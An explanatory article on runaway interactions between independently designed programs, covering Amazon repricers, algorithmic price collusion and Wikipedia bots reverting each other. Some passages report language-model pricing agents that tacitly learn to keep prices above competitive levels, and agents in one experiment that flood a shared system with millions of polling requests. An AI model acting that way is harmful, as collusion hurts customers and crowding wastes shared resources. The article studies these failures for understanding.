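# Runaway interactions between independently designed bots and algorithms

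## What counts as a runaway interaction

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a textbook on fly development to nearly $23.7 million, as the biologist Michael Eisen recounted in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Each program set its price by applying a simple rule to the other's latest price. Neither seller could have wanted that price, and as far as anyone can tell, neither program malfunctioned.

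In a runaway interaction, programs that different people wrote or configured react to one another repeatedly, with a result that none of those people intended. The process continues until it reaches some limit. Such interactions have occurred in online shops, on Wikipedia, in messaging systems and on stock exchanges, and more recently among programs that run on language models.

A *bot* is a program that acts on a website, market or network without a person approving each action. For example, a *repricer* is a bot that sets a seller's price based on competitors' prices. An *agent* is a program that chooses its own steps toward a goal, and in the recent cases it uses a language model to choose them. Programs are *independently designed* if separate parties wrote or configured them and did not test them together.

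### The parts of a loop

Every runaway interaction involves two or more programs and a *shared state*, something all of them can read and change, such as a price listing, a wiki page, a message channel, or an exchange's order book (the list of buy and sell offers waiting for a match). The connection can be unplanned. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports from talks with companies that few of them link their agents on purpose. Agents working for different employees can still interact through the same documents, calendars and code.

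Each program also has a rule, which can be very simple, for reacting to the shared state. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats a group of agents as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change over time according to equations. These quantities include the agents' actions and surroundings, and also their strategies if the agents learn. In most of the older cases, the programs learn nothing and do little more than multiply a number or check a page against a list, so a runaway interaction does not require intelligence on either side.

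The delay between a change and the reaction to it determines how long people have to notice the loop. The booksellers' loop repeated once a day. In the Wikipedia records that Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues analysed in *Even good bots fight* (2017), about a month typically passed between one bot undoing another's edit and the next time this happened. Trading programs respond within fractions of a second. Hammond and colleagues single out speed as what distinguishes market crashes of this type from slower feedback loops, such as those behind some wars and ecological disasters.

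Finally, the process stops because of a built-in cap, a full queue, an exhausted budget, or a person who happens to look. The textbook's price came down because, in Eisen's words, "somebody ultimately noticed".

### Feedback and loop gain

The repeated reacting is a *feedback loop*, which Hammond and colleagues define as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its own input, which can either amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. In a runaway interaction, the system is the whole set of programs. One program's output becomes another's input, and the effect eventually returns to the program where it began.

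The *loop gain*, *g*, is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a change, and it determines whether the change grows or fades. If a price moves by 100 and *g* stays the same, the change after *n* rounds is 100 × *g*ⁿ.

| Rounds | Gain of 1.1 | Gain of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 |
| 2 | 121 | 81 |
| 5 | 161 | 59 |
| 10 | 259 | 35 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 0.5 |

The two loops look much alike for the first round or two. By the tenth, one change is more than seven times the other.

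Loop gain depends on the combination of programs. If program A answers every change in a rival's price with a change 1.25 times as large, and the rival answers with 0.88 of A's change, the loop gain is 1.25 × 0.88 = 1.1. The price runs away even though the rival shrinks every change it receives. If the rival instead answers with 0.72 of A's change, the gain is 1.25 × 0.72 = 0.9 and the disturbance dies out. A's code is the same in both cases, so no one could predict the outcome from that code alone. Eisen gave the same condition for the textbook's price, with two sellers reacting "by factors whose products were greater than 1".

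How quickly a change grows depends on the delay in each round as well as the gain. At a gain of 1.1, a change doubles in a little over seven rounds, which takes about a week if the programs complete one round a day and less than a second if they complete ten rounds a second.

The formula assumes a constant gain, but real gains change. For example, a trading program's sales move the price much further when there are few buyers. Hammond and colleagues warn that a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents, can abruptly tip a system into a different kind of behaviour. A loop's gain could therefore stay below 1 for years and then rise above it without any change to the loop's code.

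### Four patterns

The toy example shows *growth*, in which each reaction is larger than the last. Growth eventually becomes obvious because the numbers get absurd.

In *undoing*, two rules call for different states of the same thing, such as two forms of one link, and each program restores its own version whenever it finds the other. Each full loop leaves the page as it was, so the gain is 1 and the disagreement neither grows nor fades. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that some pairs of Wikipedia bots did this for years. Undoing closely resembles what programmers call *livelock*, which *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) defines as a situation where processes stay active but make no meaningful progress. (In a deadlock, every process is stuck waiting for another.) Livelocks are hard to find even for someone who has all the code, because the number of possible states grows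 exponentially with the number of processes. They are harder still for the owners of two independently designed bots, since each may know only one of the two rules.

In an *endless reply*, each message triggers another. Two automatic responders that answer everything they receive will answer each other, one message at a time, for as long as both stay switched on. If a third responder joins them on a shared mailing list, every message draws two replies, so a single message leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. Agents that run on language models have a similar shared channel. In the formal model of *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a message from one agent to another is added to the working text of both, so it can affect whatever either of them does next.

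*Crowding* can start without any exchange between programs, when programs with similar rules react to the same signal at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents had to push jobs through a system of limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they started background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests produced 117 accepted jobs, or about one in 20,000. Hammond and colleagues describe the market equivalent, in which many trading programs with similar strategies follow closely related signals and all try to sell together. Crowding becomes a loop when its effect serves as the next signal, as when selling lowers the price and the lower price prompts more selling.

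Crowding in this sense requires a shared state. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification can repeat identically across every agent an organisation starts from it. If a thousand copies made the same mistake on a thousand unrelated tasks, the failure would be serious, but the copies would not have interacted.

A single interaction can also combine these patterns. A market crash can begin with crowding and continue as growth, and two bots stuck undoing each other's changes may generate a stream of automatic notices that other programs reply to.

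### Bugs, attacks and competition

An ordinary bug lies in one program, and its author can in principle reproduce it by running that program alone. A runaway interaction occurs only when both programs are running. Jeffrey Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, called such behaviour "emergent" because people cannot easily predict it from the behaviour of the components, and he expected more unwanted emergent behaviour as software became more interconnected. The computer scientist John Rushby, in his slides on *Emergent Misbehavior*, thought such failures were probably just unexpected rather than emergent, though he allowed that in complicated enough settings it may help to treat them as different in kind.

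*Pandora's Toolbox* formally constructs two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a pair. This proves that such pairs are possible but doesn't show how common they are. The repricer A above suggests that they need not be unusual. If a rival changes its price once and then holds it, A adjusts once and stops, whatever the price. Only a rival that keeps reacting can make A run away.

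Even a single designer who controls every agent faces a version of the problem. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) traces it to two approximations. The designer splits one overall aim into a specification for each agent, then builds behaviour that only roughly meets each specification. Part of the aim can be lost at each step. The problem is harder when designers work independently, because nobody has specified an overall aim.

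Still, runaway interactions are hard to separate cleanly from bugs. Eisen remarked that the booksellers' algorithms had no built-in sanity check on the prices they produced. That omission could fairly be called a defect in each algorithm, though one that could have gone unnoticed as long as the rival's price didn't change.

An attack requires intent to harm. Tsvetkova and colleagues sorted internet bots into benevolent and malevolent ones, and classed the programs of high-frequency traders (firms that buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little for long) as malevolent because they exploit markets in ways that raise volatility and cause crashes. That reasoning relies on effects, but intent is the better test for studying what happens when independently designed programs interact. By that test, a trading program that contributes to a crash nobody planned belongs with the repricers,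 and a computer virus does not. Attacks and runaway interactions can overlap, because people can deliberately take advantage of a loop that nobody intended. Eisen and the people he talked to soon began thinking of ways to exploit sellers whose next price they could predict to the fifth significant digit.

Ordinary competition is harder to distinguish from a runaway interaction. The difficulty does not arise on Wikipedia, where the bots follow the same rules and work toward the same goal, as Taha Yasseri, one of the study's co-authors, explained in an interview (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, 2017). Shops and traders do compete, and a price war is also a feedback loop. But when two sellers undercut each other by a cent at a time until the price reaches cost, the result is roughly what an undercutting rule should produce, and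 their customers benefit. At $23.7 million, the textbook was of no use to either seller or to any buyer. An interaction therefore counts as runaway if none of the owners would have chosen the outcome or accepted it beforehand as an ordinary risk of the business. Some cases, particularly among traders, will be borderline.

Hammond and colleagues instead classify failures by what the agents are trying to achieve: miscoordination among agents with the same goal, conflict among agents with different goals, and collusion where people wanted competition. The same pattern can fall under more than one of these categories. Undoing, for example, can come from miscoordination, as on Wikipedia, or from conflict, as when two owners give their agents incompatible orders. Collusion usually isn't a runaway interaction, because it tends to settle down. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents that sold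 the same goods matched one another's prices to the penny, even after the experimenters had removed every direct channel between them. That may hurt customers, but the price does not keep rising or falling.

### Degrees of independence

Independence comes in degrees. Programs are most independent when different people wrote different code, as with the programs of rival trading firms or the bots on Wikipedia. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, Wikipedia's bot owners created and ran their bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate.

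Different operators may also run the same code with different settings. For example, two shops may rent the same repricing service, and the two booksellers may have done so. Eisen could tell that their strategies differed, but he also knew that several companies were selling pricing software to Amazon retailers, so the code could have come from one supplier or two.

Copies of one language model with different instructions are the least independent bots. Anthropic's researchers observe that agents differ only in their context (the text they work from), their scaffolding (the software around the model) and the model itself. Agents that are alike in these ways make similar choices. In an early version of one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a software project the same name.

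This scale is easy to confuse with the one Reid and colleagues use, which ranks systems by how much governance the agents share, from one organisation in charge of everything, to several organisations under agreed rules, to an open environment with no central authority. The two scales often correlate, but not always. Wikipedia's bots had many authors but a single bot policy, while two strangers' agents that meet on the open web may share no rules yet run on the same model.

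How independently the programs were designed affects what a case can show. A loop between programs by different authors is direct evidence about programs that nobody tested together. A loop between copies of one model shows that conflicting instructions or a scarce resource can be enough to start one, but its frequency in the laboratory may not carry over to other mixtures of agents. Tests with copies probably exaggerate crowding, since copies are more likely than unrelated agents to do the same thing at the same moment. They could understate undoing, in which agents reverse each other's work. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same model may find it easier to reason about one another, so copies might settle a dispute that unrelated agents would prolong.

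Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because their backgrounds will differ and they presumably will not all be Claude, its own model. Hammond and colleagues think it likely that a small number of similar models will power many of the world's agents. If they are right, experiments with copies of one model are closer to ordinary conditions than they seem, and agents from unrelated companies may be much less independent than their owners suppose.

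## Pricing programs that react to each other's prices

The overpriced textbook was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a classic of developmental biology that came out in 1992 and went out of print. When a postdoc in Eisen's laboratory looked for an extra copy, Amazon listed 15 used ones from $35.54 and two new ones for well over a million dollars each. The seller profnath asked $1,730,045.91 and the seller bordeebook asked $2,198,177.95, plus $3.99 for shipping. Eisen suspected a joke until he saw that, over the past year, customers had rated profnath more than 8,000 times and bordeebook more than 125,000 times.

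A day later both copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by that evening bordeebook's had risen again, to $3,536,675.57. Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out the rule behind each price. Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

### Ten rounds to $23.7 million

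One full round multiplied each price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.26843, so prices rose by almost 27% a day and doubled in a little under three days. Starting from bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 on 8 April 2011, ten rounds at that rate give a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 that Eisen recorded on 18 April, so both programs evidently kept to their rules for those ten days. At the same rate, a climb from $100 to $1.73 million takes 41 rounds. If the programs had always run once a day, the spiral had been going for about six weeks when Eisen's postdoc went to buy the book.

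On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Whoever stepped in seems to have corrected the price and left some version of the rules running. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book back up at $237.19 on 23 April. Two days later it was $976.98, according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), and Eisen thought it was escalating again. This second climb was less regular than the first. Under the old rules, at one round a day, the cheaper copy would have been priced at about $275 on 23 April and $442 on 25 April, so somebody had probably changed the factors or the timing, or another seller had joined in.

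Neither rule was foolish on its own. Presumably profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. It is harder to see why bordeebook used its rule, which guaranteed that a cheaper copy was always on the same page. Eisen's preferred explanation, an inference, is that bordeebook did not own the book. It could list a copy anyway, count on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and then buy profnath's copy to fill the order. The asking price would have to cover that purchase and leave a profit.

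*The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) offers a different reason for pricing above a rival. If someone lists an obscure genetics book for $50, a seller with another copy may ask $55 to suggest a better copy or a better bookseller. Gregory was a bookseller, but his firm set its prices by hand, so he wrote as an observer. Nobody has confirmed either explanation, as neither Amazon nor the two sellers responded to CNN.

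### Small changes to the rules

When both rules only multiply by a fixed factor, the loop gain is the product of the two factors. Real pricing rules often do more than multiply, which can change the outcome completely. The table shows what happens under some variations on the two booksellers' rules.

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 × B | 1.270589 × A | Both rise 27% a round without limit |
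| 0.9983 × B | 0.9983 × A | Both fall 0.34% a round, down to a floor |
| 0.9983 × B | A + $20 | B levels off at about $11,765 |
| B − $0.01 | A + $20 | Both rise $19.99 a round without limit |
| B − $5 | 1.27 × A | Both rise if B starts above $23.52 and fall if it starts below |
| 0.9983 × B, at most $200 | 1.270589 × A | Prices stop at $200 and $254.12 |

If two sellers each undercut the other by profnath's tiny margin, the price halves after about 204 rounds. That takes nearly seven months at one round a day, or 17 hours at one round every five minutes.

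A fixed margin matters less as the price grows. If B adds $20 to A's price, the step is large at $100, but at $11,765 it only offsets A's 0.17% undercut, so the price stops rising there, at a level still absurd for a textbook. If A undercuts by a cent instead, the price rises without limit, but it takes more than a million rounds to get from $100 to $23.7 million.

The pair with a $5 undercut and a 27% markup sends prices spiraling upward or makes them collapse, depending on the starting price. A seller who tested the two programs on a $60 book would therefore not learn how they would price a $15 one.

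A price cap in either program is enough to limit both prices. Victor Rosenman, the chief executive of the repricing firm Feedvisor, told CNN that the lack of a cap was a "very basic mistake" and that the case surprised him.

The effect of a third seller depends on which prices the programs read. If profnath's program had undercut the cheapest new copy on the page, whoever was selling it, a third seller offering a new copy at a fixed $50 would have kept profnath's price at $49.92 and bordeebook's at $63.42. The 15 used copies had no such effect, so both programs apparently ignored them. A third seller who also reacts adds another factor to the product of the sellers' price ratios. If profnath follows bordeebook, bordeebook follows a newcomer, and the newcomer charges 0.75 times profnath's price, the product is 0.951, and prices fall by 5% a round instead of rising by 27%.

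### Undercutting and price cycles

Most repricers undercut competing sellers, as profnath's did. Gregory saw that this mostly drove prices down across the used-book trade, often to a penny, and that sellers made their money on shipping.

Greenwald and Kephart had simulated such a race at IBM more than a decade earlier, in *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999). Their market had 1,000 buyers and five sellers, each with a "pricebot", their word for a program that sets prices to maximise profit. The product cost each seller 0.50, and no buyer would pay more than 1.00. Three quarters of the buyers looked for the lowest price, and the rest picked a seller at random. Each program repeatedly chose the price that would earn the most if its rivals' prices stayed the same.

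Prices began near 1.00. One seller went 0.002 lower and won all the bargain hunters, the next went 0.002 below that, and so on down to about 0.53. The cheapest seller gets all the bargain hunters and a fifth of the random buyers, or 80% of sales. A seller charging 1.00 gets only a fifth of the random buyers, or 5% of sales, but makes 0.50 on each one. Averaged over every sale in the market, that is 0.025, which the cheapest seller also earns at a price of 0.53125, where its margin is 0.03125. Below that price, a seller earns more by going back to 1.00 than by cutting again. One seller raised its price, the others followed, and the next price war began.

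Each program assumed that its rivals would keep their prices fixed, which was wrong almost all the time. Even so, the sellers earned an average of 0.0515, about twice what they earned when every program drew its prices from the mix recommended in game theory.

A second kind of pricebot used no information about rivals or buyers. It kept moving its price in one direction until its profit fell, then reversed. Five of these pricebots drifted up to almost the highest price buyers would pay and earned 0.0841 each, compared with 0.10 under perfect price-fixing. Price wars started among them, but required a lucky sequence of steps. As soon as one seller lowered its price by too little to undercut its rival, its profit fell and it went back to raising its price.

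Greenwald and Kephart also found that a seller who repriced faster than the rest earned substantially more. They expected an arms race in speed, which would leave people with less and less time to notice a loop.

On Amazon, sellers of the same product share one page, and Amazon steers most buyers to a single featured offer, usually the cheapest, so sellers have a strong incentive to undercut each other. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that firms cut their prices by 16.93% after they started using a repricing tool, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. Customers gained, but the tool works less well for a seller once rivals use it too, because two undercutting programs quickly push each other down to their minimum prices.

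Repricing companies responded with "resetting" strategies. A typical one undercuts rivals until the price reaches the seller's minimum, then jumps to the seller's maximum in the hope that rivals will follow. Programs that reset once a day mostly do so at night, when few people are buying and a high price loses few sales. Resetting relies on the rival's undercutting rule. If the cheapest offer jumps from $12 to $20, a program that always goes two cents lower raises its price to $19.98. The two programs then undercut each other back down over some 400 steps, and the cycle repeats.

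Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted resetting. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle equals what a monopolist would charge. It also predicts that cycling, which was still fairly rare even among products with at least one repricer, could spread much further if the available tools stay the same.

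These cycles are at most weak examples of runaway interactions, because the price stays between limits that people chose and the owner of the resetting program wants the price to jump. The owner of the undercutting program may not know that the program helps raise the price, but would be unlikely to object.

### A failure in one vendor's software

A program that undercuts competitors' prices needs a reliable minimum price to keep it from selling too low. On Friday 12 December 2014, those minimums failed for sellers on Amazon's UK site who used RepricerExpress, a tool from a company in Derry. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that their goods went on sale for as little as a penny between 7pm and 8pm. The company's website had described the service as "risk free and safe in every way". According to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon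 repricing?*, the software mispriced thousands of items, although it was never supposed to go below the minimum each seller had set.

The video games retailer Go2Games had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods when it spoke to Channel 4 News. Some businesses lost up to $30,000 (Smith, *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell*, 2014). Amazon cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders (Engadget, *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny*, 2014).

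Two undercutting programs without floors would also drive prices down to a penny, so the two kinds of failure could look identical to a customer. According to the reports, however, the cause was a fault in RepricerExpress, which needed no rival program to trigger it. The safeguard was part of the same software as the fault, so it failed for many customers within the same hour. A better test at the company could have caught the fault, whereas no test of profnath's program alone would have revealed the spiral in the textbook's price.

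### Prices that settle too high

Pricing programs can also reach a steady price that is higher than competition should allow. Economists compare this price with the competitive price, at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which sellers would choose if they acted as a single firm.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a market of four sellers with a production cost of 1.00, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The monopoly price is hard to hold because each seller gains by cutting its price, unless the others will respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. If three sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, its profit per period rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and the others' profits fall to 0.08.

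*Algorithmic collusion* usually means that pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level although nobody told them to. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept to around 2015 and credits a 2020 experiment with making it a heated topic. In that experiment, described in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had sellers set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program continually updates its estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given recent prices in the market. It mostly charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price.

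The programs also learned to maintain those prices. After a seller cut its price, prices stayed low for a period and then gradually returned to the high level, which made the cut unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues got the same result when sellers had different costs or faced different demand, when there were more sellers, and when conditions were uncertain.

Other economists doubt that the result carries over to different programs, and Lee summarises the dispute. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that prices can look collusive just because the programs stopped exploring too early and got stuck. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the program's design, particularly whether it also learns from what other prices would have earned. The punishments count against the idea that Calvano's programs were stuck, but they come from one learning method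 in one kind of market.

Newer tests suggest that many methods do compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven standard learning methods, including each with itself, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB had reached the competitive range, as had five of the seven with it. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed close to the highest level allowed.

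The programs learned very slowly. Pairs in which neither program used its rival's price needed a median of about 600,000 periods to reach the competitive range. With a new price every five minutes, that is nearly six years, and few real markets stay the same that long. The prices customers pay may therefore depend more on how the programs behave while still learning than on the prices they eventually reach.

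High prices may not require a threat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies much simpler programs, which estimate demand from sales data and then charge the price that looks best under the estimate. Suppose two sellers use such programs, neither program accounts for the rival's price, and both happen to raise prices in the same week. Each seller loses few customers because the other's price has risen too. Both programs then underestimate how easily buyers leave, which favors keeping prices high.

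The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in their pricing behaviour, because they had no list of buyers. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available. In a 2021 version of the paper, they reported that profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In their 2020 working paper, they reported that where two stations shared a local market, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did.

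The strongest part of this evidence is the difference between one station adopting the software and two doing so. If the software had simply made a station better at judging demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

Assad and colleagues inferred, rather than observed, which stations had adopted the software. Stations also choose when to adopt, perhaps because their local market is already changing. To deal with that, the researchers used adoption decisions at the stations' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station. They could not look inside the programs, so they could not tell whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or simply matched them so fast that a cut won no customers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, discusses a third possibility, that one software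 supplier coordinates its customers' prices in a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Stations coordinated this way would not be running independently designed programs.

### Language models as sellers

Sellers that run on language models reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs do. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 agents the pricing task that Calvano and colleagues had built and told them in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the instruction's wording affected how much more.

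The prices such agents settle on can be easy to shift. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents running on GPT-5 mini settled 57% above the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones ended up 29% below it. When told to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, the patient pair also ended up 29% below the competitive price. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a similar instruction did not reduce collusion and only outside enforcement did. Their sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and only some ran on GPT-5 mini, so a prompt's success in one market is weak evidence that it will work in another.

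The way a seller connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and chose a new price every period could keep prices high even when the cheapest seller took every sale. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and, every 25 periods, chose the probabilities a program used to draw prices. Two of these moved toward the competitive price. When agents with different setups met, the result could be a cycle in which one set a high price and the other kept pricing just below it, until the first briefly cut its price to win back some sales. This resembled Amazon's reset cycles, although neither agent had been instructed to produce them.

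Lee's experiment comes closest to a market of independently designed programs. In each market, four sellers ran for 200 periods on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Some markets used four copies of one model, and others used a mixture. Lee ran each combination 20 times. Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for four Gemini agents and 24% for four DeepSeek agents.

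The GPT agents got none of it, although they charged the highest prices. In 14 of 20 runs their prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, so far above the monopoly price that many buyers left the market. The agents' written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices and adjust when the gap grew too wide, so the whole market followed whichever seller had last changed its price. In two other runs the price drifted below cost.

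Mixing models did not reliably make markets more competitive. Pairs of Gemini and Claude agents captured 92% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, more than either model captured when paired with copies of itself. Claude and DeepSeek together captured 33%, less than the average of their same-model results. These differences between mixtures are uncertain because none remains statistically significant after Lee's correction for seven comparisons.

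The pattern in stability is much clearer. Prices settled in at least 14 of 20 runs for every combination without GPT agents, and in at most five of 20 for every combination with them. Two GPT agents among four sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in most runs, and the owners of the other two agents could not have discovered this by testing their agents with copies of themselves. Lee used small models with reasoning off or at the minimum, and larger models might behave differently.

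A steady high price is unintended in the sense that nobody wrote it into a program, but it is not a runaway interaction. Near that price the loop gain is below 1, so if one seller changes its price, the others' reactions bring the price back, as happened after the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. The sellers also like the outcome.

Lee's GPT markets, by contrast, count as a mild runaway. Their prices kept wandering, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing, though nothing grew as fast as the price of the fly book.

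Collusive prices can also last longer than runaway ones. A bookseller asking $23.7 million sells nothing and eventually has a reason to check the listing, while two petrol stations earning unusually good margins have no reason to check their prices. Competition law generally requires an agreement between the firms, which is hard to find when two programs set the price and their owners never spoke.

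## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Two bots that keep undoing each other's edits on Wikipedia are harder to notice than a runaway price, because the page looks normal and the only sign of trouble is in its history, the public list of all its past versions. In 2017 two groups of researchers searched these histories for bots in conflict. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to help often conflict, sometimes for years. Geiger and Halfaker, in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, concluded that nearly all of these apparent conflicts were routine maintenance.

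### How one bot reverts another

Wikipedia's bots do repetitive work such as undoing vandalism, correcting spelling and repairing links. They usually make up less than 0.1% of a language edition's editors, but in 2014 they made about 15% of all edits. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) gives the same share of edits and notes that English Wikipedia lists 2,164 bots.

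A typical editing bot visits a page, compares it with a rule for how such pages should look, and saves a new version if something doesn't match. It doesn't need to check who wrote the version it replaces. When two bots' rules require different forms of a link, the second bot to visit undoes the first one's change. If nothing else on the page has changed, the page is now identical to an earlier version, so the second bot has reverted the first without using an "undo" command.

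Both groups of researchers found reverts by looking for identical versions of a page. A program computes a hash for each version, a short code that depends on the full text. If two versions have the same hash, the later one undid every edit in between. The method works in any language and on millions of pages because nobody has to read the text.

A matching hash shows that one edit cancelled another, but not why. Hash matching also misses a revert if someone changes anything else on the page between the two edits, even a single comma, because the full texts no longer match. Revert counts based on it can therefore include harmless events and leave out real conflicts, especially on pages that people edit often.

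### An average of 105 reverts per bot

Tsvetkova and colleagues applied the method to articles in 13 language editions, from Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 until 2010 or, for some editions, 2011. They identified 1,549 bots and matched each one to its owner. They treated bots with the same owner as one bot, and ignored any revert of a bot by itself or its owner. In the remaining reverts, one person's bot had undone the work of another person's bot. They took these as a measure of disagreement, since earlier research had linked repeated reverts among human editors to conflict.

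Over the decade, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with three times each for people reverting other people. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia.

The bots also reverted each other much more slowly than people did. Successive reverts between two people typically came two minutes, a day or a year apart, while those between two bots typically came about a month apart. People can use tools that alert them as soon as a few chosen articles change, whereas bots work through articles systematically and return to an article only when they reach it again. Wikipedia also requires most bots to wait ten seconds between edits, so a bot that follows this rule needs 116 days to edit a million pages.

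When one person reverts another's edit, the other usually does not revert back. Bots returned each other's reverts much more often. The number of reverts between bots grew through the decade, and the share of pairs with reverts in both directions did not fall, so Tsvetkova and colleagues inferred that bot owners had not become quicker at spotting conflicts. The researchers called the disagreements a waste of resources, probably caused by a lack of coordination between owners.

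Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Until 2013, each article carried its own list of links to the articles on the same subject in other languages. If an article existed in 50 languages and someone renamed it in one of them, a bot had to update the other 49 pages. Four of these bots, Xqbot, EmausBot, SieBot and VolkovBot, were among those that reverted other bots most. The articles that bots reverted most also tended to be the same in every language, including those on Uzbekistan, Estonia, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected that bots kept correcting each other because they followed the slightly different naming rules of different editions.

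The researchers noted that bots edit far more than people, so they have far more opportunities to revert anyone. For example, a bot that reverted other bots 105 times in 100,000 edits would use about one edit in a thousand for reverts, while a person who reverted other people three times in 30 edits would use one in ten. In the actual data, too, reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The gap between the Portuguese and German averages disappeared once the researchers allowed for how much more the Portuguese bots edited. They also believed that the conflict they had observed no longer occurred, because the language links moved in 2013 to Wikidata, a shared database that all editions draw on.

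Little of this reached the public. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), described 105 reverts as three times the human rate, although 105 is 35 times the human average of three. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that bots on German Wikipedia had reverted each other only 24 times in a decade, but 24 was the average per bot.

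### Two bots that cleaned up after people

The press's favourite example was a pair of bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot. According to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Study Reveals Bot-On-Bot Editing Wars Raging On Wikipedia's Pages*, they made conflicting edits to 3,629 articles in 2009 and 2010. Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits, and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's.

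Those totals add up to roughly one revert per article, which seems low for a fight. That average suggests that on a typical page, one bot undid the other's edit once and nothing followed.

Geiger and Halfaker traced what happened on one of the pages, about relations between Japan and the United States. Both bots were fixing double redirects. When someone renames a Wikipedia article, the old title becomes a *redirect*, a page that automatically sends readers to the new title. If someone renames the article again, the first redirect leads to a second redirect instead of to the article. Bots fix this double redirect by pointing the oldest title straight at the current one.

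People renamed the article three times, each time in a dispute over a dash in the title. The original title had a hyphen between "Japan" and "United States".

| Date | Who acted | Action | Where the hyphen page pointed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | A person | Renamed the article, using a long dash without spaces | Title without spaces |
| 15 February 2009 | A second person | Added spaces around the dash | Title without spaces, now a double redirect |
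| Less than five hours later | Xqbot | Fixed the double redirect | Title with spaces |
| 15 September 2009 | A third person | Removed the spaces again | Title with spaces, now a double redirect |
| The same day | DarknessBot | Fixed the double redirect | Title without spaces |

DarknessBot's edit made the page identical to the version before Xqbot's edit, so the hash method records a revert. Within a few minutes, 24 similar reverts followed on other redirects to the same article. Yet both bots were running the same code, from a free toolkit that many bot owners use, and both edits were correct when the bots made them. If Xqbot had reached the page first in September, it would have made the same change, and Tsvetkova and colleagues would have ignored the revert because Xqbot would have been undoing its own edit.

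Both bots were responding to the three people's changes to the title, not to each other's edits, so this wasn't a feedback loop. Two bots with opposing rules would keep undoing each other's edits even if nobody else touched the page.

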